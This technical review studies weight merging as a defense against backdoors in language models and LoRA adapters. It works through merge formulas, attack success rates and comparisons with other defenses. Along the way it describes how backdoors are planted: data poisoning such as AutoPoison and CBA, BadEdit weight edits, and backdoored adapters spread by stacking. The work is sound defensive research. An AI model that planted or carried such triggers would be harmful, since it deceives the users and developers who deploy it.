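# Merging as a defense against backdoors in large language models and LoRA adapters

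## Backdoors, adapters and the arithmetic of merging

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text using billions of numbers, called weights, which it learns in training. A backdoor is behavior that someone has trained or edited into those weights and that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a rare word or a particular topic, is in the input. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Merging means combining the weights of two or more models into one, usually without further training. Developers adopted it to pool the skills of several models with little computation. Since 2024, researchers have also used it as a defense, merging a suspect model with one or more partner models to weaken any backdoor it contains.

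Most public models begin as a base model, which its developer pretrains on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset. Instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, uses requests paired with good answers. An attacker can intervene during or after fine-tuning.

### How a backdoor gets in

A common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for a text classifier: the attacker inserts the trigger into some of the training texts, replaces their correct labels with the one the attacker wants, and trains on the result. For an assistant, the attacker poisons whole answers instead of labels. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues) describes an attack called AutoPoison, in which the attacker puts an extra demand, such as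 mentioning McDonald's, in front of an ordinary instruction, has another language model write a fluent reply, and adds that reply to the instruction-tuning data. Poisoning a small share of the data can be enough. An attack named CBA, which scatters several trigger tokens over different parts of the prompt and works only when all of them are present, succeeded on every triggered input for Llama-7B with 3% of the training data poisoned. A publisher who fine-tunes a model on a poisoned public dataset will also unknowingly release a backdoored model.

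An attacker can also change a model's weights directly, without altering the training data. BadEdit, another attack that Chen and colleagues describe, ties a rare token to a chosen output by updating a small subset of the parameters with about 15 samples. A clean base model also becomes backdoored when a user adds a backdoored adapter, which is a small file of changes to the model. Outsourced fine-tuning carries a similar risk, since a user without the necessary hardware sends a dataset to a provider, who controls the whole training run and sends back a model.

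Someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face, a public repository that held more than 500,000 models when Arora and colleagues wrote, usually receives little besides the weights. Without the training data, they cannot search it for poisoned examples. The trigger is also hard to guess, because it may be a rare word, an inserted sentence, a grammatical template, a pattern of synonyms, a writing style, or a topic such as Joe Biden, and some attacks need several triggers at once. Many older defenses require the training data or some knowledge of the attack, whereas merging requires only the weights and a suitable model or adapter to merge them with.

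### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a defense by two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy (CACC or CDA) is the model's performance on inputs without a trigger. A good defense lowers ASR and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

For a classifier, Arora and colleagues compute ASR by adding the trigger to test inputs, changing each label to the attacker's target, and counting how often the model predicts the changed label. Even a model with no backdoor scores above zero, because its ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attacker. On SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, a clean model scored 8.6% against a trigger made of rare words and 41.4% against BITE, an attack whose triggers are words already associated with one label. An ASR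 of 45% after a defense would therefore be a failure against the rare-word trigger but close to the best obtainable result against BITE.

### LoRA adapters

The adapters in this field are nearly all of one kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the base model, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning would change all d × k entries. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The adapted matrix is

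W = W₀ + BA

B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing when training begins. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which the formulas below treat as part of B. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter on two kinds of attention matrix took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. The user can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another, or compute W₀ + BA once and store the sum, which lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

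A fine-tuned model's update, or task vector, is its weights minus the base model's weights. For a LoRA adapter, the update to each matrix is BA.

### Three ways to merge

Merging weights entry by entry makes sense only if the same position in two weight files does a comparable job. Two networks trained from separate random starting points may place the same function in different neurons, so averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used merging library, lists identical architecture and initialization as the key requirement of the standard methods. Models fine-tuned from the same base meet this requirement. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that such models are typically connected by a path in weight space along which the loss, the error that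 training minimizes, stays nearly constant.

**Linear averaging** is the simplest rule. With θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of the two models and t for the share given to the second,

θ = (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂

and n models with equal shares give θ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n.

**Spherical linear interpolation**, or SLERP, treats the weights of each layer as one long vector and moves from the first model's vector to the second's along an arc instead of a straight line. If φ is the angle between the two vectors,

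θ = [sin((1 − t)φ)/sin φ]·θ₁ + [sin(tφ)/sin φ]·θ₂

For small x, sin x is almost equal to x, so when φ is small the first coefficient becomes (1 − t)φ/φ = 1 − t and the second becomes t, as in the linear average. The angles between related language models are small. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found a cosine above 0.99 between the base and instruction-tuned versions for the blocks of all eight model pairs, which means an angle of at most about 8 degrees. Two models that are each 8 degrees from a common base are at most 16 degrees apart. At 16 degrees and t = ½, SLERP gives each model a coefficient of 0.505, compared with 0.5 in the linear average. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.9993 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, and at that angle the two rules agree to about one part in 5,000.

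Measured results agree with the geometry. When Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model with the chat version of Llama 2, the linear and SLERP merges scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks. The version of SLERP in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) switches to the linear formula when the two vectors are nearly parallel. The equivalence can fail when SLERP is applied to the updates instead of the whole weights, as in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024), because two updates can point in very different directions. SLERP also takes only two models at a time, so the order of merging affects the result. If two models are merged equally and a third is then added at t = ½, the third gets half the weight and the first two get about a quarter each.

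**TIES** works on updates and is less gentle. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, wanted to stop averaging from washing out useful changes, which happens when one model's important change meets negligible or opposite changes in the others. The method runs in steps:

1. Compute each model's update, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the base.
2. Trim: keep the largest entries of each update by size (the top 20% in the default recipe) and set the rest to zero.
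3. Elect a sign for each parameter by adding up the trimmed values of all the models and taking the sign of the total.
4. For each parameter, average only the values that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.
5. Multiply the result by a constant λ (1 by default) and add it to θ₀.

Suppose a backdoored model changed some parameter by 0.06, while the changes in its two partners were so small that trimming removed them. Linear averaging would leave at most slightly more than 0.02 of the change. TIES averages only the remaining value, so it keeps all 0.06. If the partners had instead moved that parameter by −0.04 and −0.05, TIES would elect the negative sign and discard the backdoored model's change. A defender who uses TIES therefore cannot count on a fixed rate of dilution. By contrast, the TIES formula in Chen and colleagues' paper covers two models and always divides by 2, so it halves a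 change that only one of them holds.

### What averaging does to an update

With the linear average the rate is fixed. Let n models come from one base, so that θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ. Their average is

(θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

The n copies of the base, divided by n, give back one whole copy, while each update shrinks to 1/n of its size. Now split the updates into parts. Let s be whatever all n models learned in common, uᵢ what is peculiar to model i, and b a backdoor that only the first model holds. Then the average is

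θ₀ + s + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n + b/n

Averaging keeps the shared part at full strength and reduces the backdoor to 1/n of its strength. Arora and colleagues similarly explain that adding models lowers ASR because the backdoor pattern becomes a minority. They also require the partner models to do the same task as the suspect model. This restriction follows from the formula, because a skill that only the suspect model has belongs to u₁, and averaging dilutes it as much as it dilutes the backdoor.

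Merging can dilute a backdoor even when the partner models have backdoors of their own. If each of five models carries a different backdoor, averaging them reduces each backdoor to a fifth of its strength. If m of the n models carry the same backdoor, it falls only to m/n, and if all of them carry it, it stays at full strength as part of s. Anything already present in the base model, such as a hidden goal, is part of θ₀, and adding more partners from the same base will not dilute it.

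### Averaging adapters

For LoRA adapters the same result holds if the defender averages the products BA. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately, which looks equivalent, gives something else. With two adapters, the average of the products is

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

while the product of the averages is

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) + ¼(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last bracket contains the cross terms. In an adapter, A is applied to the input and B maps the result to a change in the output, so B₂A₁ passes the output of the first adapter's A through the second adapter's B, although the two matrices were not trained together. If the first adapter holds the backdoor, B₁A₁ is scaled by a quarter instead of a half, but A₁ still responds to the trigger, and its output now also passes through B₂. With n adapters, each adapter's own product is scaled by 1/n², and there are n(n − 1) cross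 terms.

The cross terms are also arbitrary. Changing the sign of every entry in both A₂ and B₂ reverses the sign of both cross terms but leaves the product B₂A₂, and therefore the adapter's behavior, unchanged. If two adapters were identical and one were rewritten this way, their A and B matrices would average to zero.

The problem is familiar in federated learning, where many participants each train an adapter and a server combines them. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the expansion for any number of participants, and *PreLort* (2026) treats the gap as a basic difficulty of combining adapters. Servers still combine the factors separately because training has to continue on A and B. A defender who merges once doesn't need to continue training and can add the products directly to the base. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), a study of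 LoRA merging, combining the factors separately typically reduced performance by more than 10% on average, compared with multiplying them before merging.

### A worked example

Before a language model picks its next token it gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and the candidate with the highest logit is the most probable. Suppose that without a trigger the correct answer leads the attacker's answer by 4 logits, and that in the backdoored model the trigger adds 10 to the attacker's answer. The attacker then wins by 6. Average that model with clean partners that share its base and also favor the correct answer by 4, and the lead stays at 4 while the trigger's contribution shrinks:

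| Models averaged | Added by the trigger | Attacker's margin | Chance of the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +6 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 5 | +1 | 73% |
| 3 | 3.3 | −0.7 | 34% |
| 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 18% |

The last column assumes that the model samples at random according to its probabilities and that these two answers are the only candidates. A model that always picks the most likely answer still gives the triggered answer when two models are merged, but gives the clean answer with three. The number of models must exceed the trigger's strength divided by the clean lead, which here is 10/4 = 2.5. With the same clean lead, a 20-logit trigger would require six models.

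The example assumes that the logits change in proportion to the weights, so that a third of the backdoor update yields a third of the push, but real networks are not linear. Yang and colleagues describe methods that fine-tune a linearized version of the model so that merged updates interfere less, but ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee linear behavior. If the trigger works through changes in two successive layers whose effects multiply, halving both leaves a quarter of the push, and merging weakens the backdoor more than the table suggests. If the backdoor is strong enough to saturate, half of the update may still produce most of the push. Consistent with this, the first averaging experiments, in February 2024, found large differences between kinds of trigger.

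The example also assumes that the three models have equal clean margins. If the two partners favored the correct answer by only 1 logit each, the average lead of the three models would be (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, and the diluted trigger, at 3.3, would still exceed it.

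## February 2024: averaging a backdoored model with other models

Researchers proposed weakening backdoors with clean weights before the averaging experiments of 2024. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) builds on the fact that a defender can nearly always download a clean copy of the base model. The defender in the paper has a fine-tuned version of BERT, a Google language model that developers often turn into text classifiers. They suspect it contains a backdoor and have only a few clean examples of the task.

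Fine-mixing takes two steps. The defender first builds a mixed model by taking each weight from one of the two models:

w_mix = w_pre ⊙ (1 − m) + w_b ⊙ m

Here w_pre is the pretrained weights, w_b is the backdoored weights, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask m is a random list of ones and zeros in which a chosen share ρ are ones. Because w_b is w_pre plus the fine-tuning update τ, the mix equals w_pre + τ ⊙ m. It keeps a random share ρ of the update's entries at full size and deletes the rest, whereas averaging shrinks every entry by the same factor. In the second step, the defender fine-tunes the mixed model on the clean examples (64 sentences in the main tests).

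Zhang and colleagues also repaired the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word in the model. Some attacks change little besides the trigger word's embedding, and fine-tuning on a few dozen clean sentences usually leaves it unchanged because those sentences rarely contain the word. The defender therefore restores the original embeddings of the 200 words whose vectors changed most relative to the logarithm of the word's frequency.

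Seven attacks on each of three sentiment datasets had an ASR of 100% before any defense. Fine-mixing lowered the average to 16.6% on SST-2, 17.9% on IMDB (movie reviews) and 12.0% on Amazon product reviews, and reduced accuracy by about two points. Fine-tuning the backdoored model on the same 64 sentences without mixing left ASR at practically 100%. Fine-mixing worked less well on tasks that compare two sentences. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, one backdoor with a sentence as its trigger succeeded 86.0% of the time after Fine-mixing with 64 examples and 21.9% of the time with 512.

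When the researchers left out the second step, mixing alone still removed a rare-word backdoor at a ρ of about 0.3, but accuracy dropped sharply. Based on the formula, this is probably because the pretrained model has not learned the task, so deleting most of the update deletes most of the skill along with the backdoor, and the clean examples have to restore it. A partner model that already does the task would avoid this loss.

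### Averaging with models that do the same task

Arora and colleagues proposed partners of this kind in February 2024, in a paper published in that year's Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They hypothesized that the partners would outweigh the backdoor signal, and combined the models by the equal-share linear average, which they call WAG (for "weight average"). The partners may come from a public repository, and may have backdoors themselves as long as the triggers differ. Arora and colleagues call this the first use of merging to clean a backdoored model. Fine-mixing had already combined two sets of weights for that purpose but, unlike WAG, it needed clean data and further training.

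They tested five attacks. The third column below shows each attack's effect on one SST-2 review, "it's a scattershot affair, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant".

| Attack | Trigger | Change to the review |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | One, three or five rare tokens (such as "cf" or "tq") at random positions | Adds "tq" after "affair" |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | Adds "I watched this movie" at the end |
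| Syntactic | A sentence structure that is rare in the training data | Keeps only the second half, starting with "when" |
| LWS | Synonyms chosen by a trained model | Replaces "hits" with "touches" and "it" with "sediment" |
| BITE | Several ordinary words that the attacker ties to one label | Adds "maybe", "even" and "really", among others, and replaces "hits" with "misses" |

The four datasets were SST-2, OLID (tweets labeled offensive or not), AG News (news items on four topics) and QNLI. Their training sets ranged from 10,000 examples for QNLI to 108,000 for AG News. The attacker's target label was "negative" on SST-2, "not offensive" on OLID, "sports" on AG News and "entailment" on QNLI, meaning the sentence answers the question. In the main experiments, Arora and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, fine-tuned BERT on it for three epochs (passes through the data), and averaged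 the results of three runs.

### Results on SST-2

The researchers merged each backdoored model with one clean model, all five backdoored models with one another, and all five with the clean model. The table gives ASR in percent. The last column is the mean of the five attacks, calculated for this report where the paper does not give it.

| Models averaged | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE | Mean |
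|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 | 95.0 |
| Backdoored + one clean | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 | 51.3 |
| Five backdoored | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 | 25.5 |
| Five backdoored + one clean | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 | 23.1 |
| Clean model alone | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 | 18.4 |

Clean accuracy was between 92.7% and 93.1% in every merge, compared with an average of 92.4% for the backdoored models alone. So averaging did not reduce accuracy on this task, which all six models had learned from versions of the same dataset.

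Merging with four backdoored models was a far better defense than merging with one clean model. This is what dilution should produce, since each backdoor, including those in the four added models, keeps a fifth of its strength in a merge of five models, compared with half in a merge of two.

The BadNet and InsertSent attacks both had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before merging. Merging with one clean model reduced it to 59.3% for BadNet and 34.7% for InsertSent. An ASR of 100% means only that the trigger nearly always succeeds. It doesn't measure by how large a margin the trigger succeeds, so it doesn't indicate how many models a defender will need to merge in.

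Arora and colleagues then repeated the six-model merge with larger models: RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, and the seven-billion-parameter language models Llama 2 and Mistral. To save computation, they trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers in Llama 2 and Mistral. On SST-2, the merged models had an ASR of 5.0% to 8.1% for BadNet and 20.7% to 22.1% for LWS. BITE again had the highest ASR, at 37.8% to 42.8%. On QNLI, Llama 2 had a higher ASR than the other models for InsertSent (17.1%) and Syntactic (19.8%).

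Merging also neutralized RIPPLEs, an attack that poisons pretrained weights so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. The researchers planted this backdoor in BERT, fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 data, and merged it with the other backdoored models.

### Correcting for a clean model's own rate

Merging all six models left BITE with an ASR of 47.5%, only 6.1 points above the 41.4% that a clean model scores through its ordinary mistakes.

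*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how large this effect can be by running several attacks' test texts through clean and poisoned models. On SST-2, a clean BERT had an ASR of 8.9% with rare-word triggers and 25.5% with a syntactic trigger. With sentences rewritten in the style of the Bible, the clean model reached 80.0% and the poisoned model 94.7%, so the backdoor accounted for only about 15 points. On a hate-speech dataset, the backdoor added about one point to the same attack's ASR.

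Shen and colleagues found two causes. Rewriting can produce text unlike the training data, and a classifier makes more mistakes on such text. It can also change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one. In the BITE example above, the rewritten positive review is at least partly negative because its subject now "misses its mark". They therefore proposed reporting the difference in ASR between a poisoned model and a clean one.

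The same correction works for defenses. A merge can't be expected to push ASR below the rate of a model that has no backdoor, so the useful question is how much of the excess over that rate it removes:

share removed = (ASR before − ASR after) / (ASR before − ASR of a clean model)

The next table applies this to the five-attack averages for the merge of all six models. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

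| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean model | Raw fall | Share of excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 71.9 points | 94% |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 46.3 points | 85% |
| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 88.2 points | 99% |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 72.4 points | 87% |

Arora and colleagues report an average reduction of about 75%, close to the 73% that these four rows give without subtracting the clean model's rate. The attack success rate fell only about half as many points on OLID as on AG News, but it had less room to fall. A clean OLID classifier already labels 42.4% of the altered offensive tweets harmless, so merging could lower the rate by at most 54.4 points without doing better than a clean model. On AG News, the target is one topic of four, and a clean model rarely mistakes other news for sports.

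The correction also changes how the attacks compare. Measured against the clean model, merging removed nearly the same share of the excess for BITE (85%) and LWS (86%) on SST-2, although it lowered BITE by 34 points and LWS by 66. Across the twenty pairs of attack and dataset, the lowest share removed was 74%, for InsertSent on OLID.

Merging can remove most of a backdoor's effect and still leave an attacker with something useful. On QNLI, it removed 80% of InsertSent's effect, but the ASR was still 28.9%, 17 points above the 11.7% of a clean model.

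### Comparison with four other defenses

Arora and colleagues compared averaging with two defenses that need the training data and two that work on a finished model. Anti-backdoor Learning (ABL) finds a few likely poisoned examples, then trains the model in reverse on them to unlearn the link between trigger and label. Z-Defense removes training texts that contain phrases with a suspiciously strong tie to one label. ONION uses the language model GPT-2 to delete words that look out of place in an input. DAN flags inputs whose internal representations in the model differ from those of clean examples.

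| Dataset | No defense | ABL | Z-Defense | ONION | DAN | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 54.5 | 39.6 | 81.5 | 29.4 | 23.1 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 96.4 | 57.1 | 88.8 | 27.2 | 50.5 |
| AG News | 91.0 | 51.1 | 40.8 | 57.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 39.2 | 35.5 | 88.5 | 3.2 | 26.5 |

The other methods' results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On AG News, ABL cut the success rates of the Syntactic and LWS attacks to zero but left BadNet's at 99.5%. Z-Defense nearly always worked well against inserted words and sentences but did almost nothing against LWS, which substitutes synonyms and so leaves no telltale phrase to remove. Averaging had no failure of this size, although every merge in the table combined the backdoored model with five others.

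DAN did better than averaging on OLID and QNLI. Arora and colleagues describe their method as closely trailing it there, but the gap is 23 points on both datasets. Their stronger objection is that DAN has to know in advance exactly how many of the inputs are poisoned, which a defender in practice would not. DAN also reached 0% against several attacks, well below a clean model's rate. This is possible because it filters inputs instead of classifying them, so the share-removed formula does not suit it.

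Averaging kept clean accuracy within about a point of the undefended models throughout. It was slightly higher on three datasets and 0.6 points lower on QNLI. ONION lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.3 points on average.

Averaging kept its advantage when the attacker poisoned less data. Against the LWS attack on SST-2, it left an ASR of 26.8% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 32.0% at 20%, while ABL and Z-Defense left an ASR of 80% or higher at every rate. On QNLI, ABL failed against LWS at 1% but almost eliminated the attack at 5% and above, where it did better than averaging.

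### Partners trained on other data

A defender will rarely find five other models trained on the same dataset as the suspect model. Arora and colleagues therefore trained clean sentiment models on IMDB, Yelp (reviews of local businesses) and Amazon data, and merged them with each backdoored SST-2 model. The means and shares below are calculated from their figures for all five attacks.

| Clean partners | BadNet | InsertSent | LWS | Mean of five attacks | Share of excess removed |
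|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 10% |
| Yelp | 84.8 | 72.9 | 82.3 | 73.8 | 28% |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 | 68.8 | 55.7 | 51% |
| IMDB + Yelp | 53.8 | 30.5 | 62.0 | 48.6 | 61% |
| IMDB + Amazon | 45.8 | 10.5 | 49.0 | 37.7 | 75% |
| Yelp + Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 | 44.7 | 30.9 | 84% |
| All three | 13.1 | 5.1 | 36.9 | 25.6 | 91% |

The IMDB model was almost useless as a single partner, while a clean SST-2 model removed 57% of the excess by the same measure. Averaging with any single partner halves the backdoor update, so the difference must come from what the partner adds. The IMDB model was trained on long reviews and may favor the right answer only weakly on SST-2's short sentences, which would give the right answer a smaller lead in the merged model for the trigger to overcome. The researchers did not measure these leads, so this is a guess.

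Merges with the IMDB model had a clean accuracy of 91.0% to 91.7%, and merges with the Amazon model 91.3% to 92.0%. A defender who didn't know the trigger could not have told from these scores that the first merge had failed.

The next test was closer to a defender's real position, because the researchers knew little about how the other models had been trained. They downloaded eight BERT sentiment models from Hugging Face and merged a backdoored SST-2 model with each of the 28 possible pairs. ASR fell a long way for all five attacks, and for BITE it fell close to a clean model's rate. Judging by their names, some of the eight models were trained on tweets and one on poems, so the partners' training data need not be a close match when there are two partners.

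Arora and colleagues still require the partners to share the suspect model's architecture and do the same task. They acknowledge that they have no theory of how many partners are needed against a given attack, and that they tested mostly data poisoning.

### Longer training and fewer partners

The attacker also controls how long the backdoored model trains. Arora and colleagues trained models for three, six or nine epochs and merged pairs of them. Merging a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean model trained for three left an ASR of 67.3%, well above the other eight combinations. Longer training probably gives the backdoor a larger margin, and averaging with equal weights doesn't adjust for how far each model has moved from the base.

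With all six models in the merge, the imbalance mattered much less. Each model could have any of three training lengths, and the researchers tested a random 200 of the 729 possible combinations. ASR varied somewhat but stayed near the clean model's rate. They found the same in 200 random combinations of models with different poisoning rates.

Later results agree that the main weakness is the number of partners needed. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares four authors with the original paper, estimates that averaging typically needs three to six related models. In its tests with RoBERTa-large on SST-2, merging two backdoored models, one BadNet and one LWS, left ASRs of 74.0% and 50.3% for the two triggers. Merging the BadNet model with one clean model left an ASR of 39.3%, lower than the 59.3% in the earlier BERT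 experiment but still far above the clean model's 4.1%.

Li and colleagues proposed replacing averaging with module switching, in which the merged model takes each weight matrix whole from one of the source models. The aim is to break up a backdoor that depends on several matrices working together. With one clean partner model, this lowered BadNet's attack success rate to 12.2%, but the defender needs 20 to 50 clean examples of each class to choose among the possible combinations.

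*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested plain averaging with increasing numbers of models, using an attack meant to take effect through merging. The attack success rate was 91.7% with two models and still above 87.5% with three, then declined as more were added, reaching 0% with seven.

### Averaging, Fisher merging and TIES

Arora and colleagues also tried two more elaborate merging rules. Fisher merging is a weighted average in which each parameter of each model counts in proportion to its Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly that model's predictions depend on the parameter. TIES trims small changes and discards those whose sign is outvoted. The mean ASRs for the six-model merge were:

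| Dataset | Averaging | Fisher merging | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 23.1 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| OLID | 50.5 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| AG News | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| QNLI | 26.5 | 29.1 | 25.7 |

TIES did slightly better than the other merging rules on three datasets, and Fisher merging was never the best. The researchers concluded that the choice of rule hardly matters, but this holds only for merges like these. TIES did worse than averaging when the other models were trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, so the researchers preferred averaging.

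The difference between TIES and averaging becomes large with two models. Li and colleagues found that a BadNet model merged with one clean partner kept an ASR of 69.2% under TIES and 39.3% under averaging. When the partner was an InsertSent model, BadNet's ASR was 88.7% under TIES and 56.3% under averaging. TIES probably does worse because it keeps an unopposed large change at full size, and one partner opposes fewer of the backdoor's changes than five do. Plain averaging is therefore a better choice than TIES for a defender with only one or two partners.

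### Three tests on instruction-tuned models

All the results so far concern classifiers. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models. In each of three tests, they merged one clean model with a backdoored model that other researchers had published.

In the first test, attackers poisoned part of the instruction-tuning data so that a trigger phrase made the model judge texts as positive, for example as praise or non-toxic. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of poisoned texts that a model wrongly called positive. It was 92% for the backdoored model, 15% for the clean model and 18% for the merged model, so merging removed 96% of the backdoored model's excess over the clean model.

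The second test used models from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find hidden triggers. These models produce a fixed harmful string when a trigger phrase appears. The researchers generated text in three ways: always taking the most probable next token (greedy search), keeping the four most probable sequences as the text grows (beam search), and drawing at random from the most probable tokens (nucleus sampling). Before merging, the string appeared in 98.5% of triggered outputs with greedy and beam search and in 97.0% with nucleus sampling. After merging, it appeared in 2.0% with all three methods. The clean model never produced it.

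They measured ordinary ability here too, on four benchmarks: WinoGrande (working out which of two things an ambiguous word refers to), PIQA (reasoning about everyday physical situations), Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage), and ARC-Easy (answering school science questions).

| Model | WinoGrande | PIQA | Lambada | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.4 | 72.5 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
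| Backdoored | 54.9 | 67.4 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| Merged | 55.7 | 70.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 |

Planting the backdoor lowered the model's scores on Lambada and ARC-Easy by almost 12 points each, and merging recovered about half to two thirds of the loss on each benchmark. The merged model scored higher than the backdoored one but lower than its clean partner on all four benchmarks, so the defender might have been better off using the partner alone.

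The third test used the attack that makes an assistant mention McDonald's. ASR here was the share of all responses that contained the name. It was 3.4% for the backdoored model, 0.2% for the merged model and 0.1% for the clean model, so merging removed nearly the whole effect, though the effect was small from the start. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is (lower is better), was 4.1 for the backdoored model, 3.9 for the merged model and 3.6 for the clean model. Their coherence scores, in the same order, were 67.0, 67.7 and 67.8.

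Merging with one clean model worked much better in these tests than it had with the SST-2 classifiers. For the fixed string, the length of the output may be part of the reason. An attack on a classifier needs only one wrong prediction, but the string appears in full only if the model picks the attacker's token at every step. If each token had a 73% chance after merging, as in the two-model row of the worked example, and the steps were independent, a ten-token string would appear in full about 4% of the time. In reality they are not independent, because a model that has begun a memorized string is more likely to continue it, and Arora and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also would not account for the first test, where the model only had to give a judgment. Starting in November 2024, other researchers found cases involving generated text in which a plain merge with one clean model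 kept the backdoor.

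## From March 2024: corrective adapters and safety-aligned partners

Averaging treats the whole fine-tuned model as suspect, but many users add a stranger's LoRA adapter to a base model from a developer they trust. In March 2024, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors in such adapters in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*. They included a first test of a corrective adapter, which a defender trains and merges in to counteract a backdoor. In November 2025, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) published *LoRATK*, a much larger version of the study with newer models, more backdoors and a different test of merging as a defense.

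### How one adapter reaches many models

An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model, so users can easily try one. On May 8, 2025, Hugging Face listed 1,909 adapters for that model, 96% of them LoRA. Users also stack adapters, such as one for coding and one for math, to give one base model both skills. A single backdoored adapter can therefore affect every combination that includes it, and inspecting the weights does not reveal the backdoor.

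The attacker's main problem is getting people to download a backdoored file. Liu and colleagues argue that few users would choose a stranger's full model over a tested one from a known developer, but that many will try an adapter that improves performance on a task they care about. The attacker therefore has to make the backdoored adapter useful for such a task.

In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a coding adapter and a math adapter for Llama-2-7B, adding backdoor data equal to 1% to 2% of the task examples. One backdoor made the model answer questions about Joe Biden negatively, and the other made it mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. With the math adapter, the average positivity of answers about Biden, which GPT-3.5 rated from 0 to 100, fell from 76.2 to 31.8. The share of OpenAI answers that named Amazon rose from 0% to 92.5%. The infected adapters scored 29.3% and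 29.9% on the MathQA benchmark, close to the clean adapter's 30.2% and above the 27.7% of the model without an adapter, so a user who tested them on math would have kept them.

The 2025 version removes most of the attacker's work. The attacker trains one adapter on backdoor data alone and merges it with task adapters that other people have published. The backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trigger activated the backdoor in the merged adapters 95.8% of the time on average. Their accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tests was 84.8%, compared with 87.5% for the task adapters alone. The score on the MBPP coding benchmark fell more, from 43.7% to 34.9%.

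### Stacking adds updates instead of averaging them

Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of stacking an infected adapter with a clean one. The table gives the 2024 results for Llama-2-7B.

| Infected adapter | Biden positivity, alone | Biden positivity, stacked | Amazon named, alone | Amazon named, stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 31.8 | 45.4 | 92.5% | 80% |
| Coding | 29.7 | 60.0 | 85% | 55% |

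A stack of two clean adapters scored 78.3 for positivity and never named Amazon. Stacking thus weakened the backdoors somewhat, but all four remained usable.

The merge rule explains why. In the notation of the first section, Liu and colleagues computed

W = W₀ + (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

If the first adapter holds the backdoor, its product B₁A₁ enters the sum at full strength. The formula does not divide by the number of adapters, so adding more of them does not dilute the backdoor as averaging does. The losses in the table must come from the clean adapter's changes and the cross terms, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

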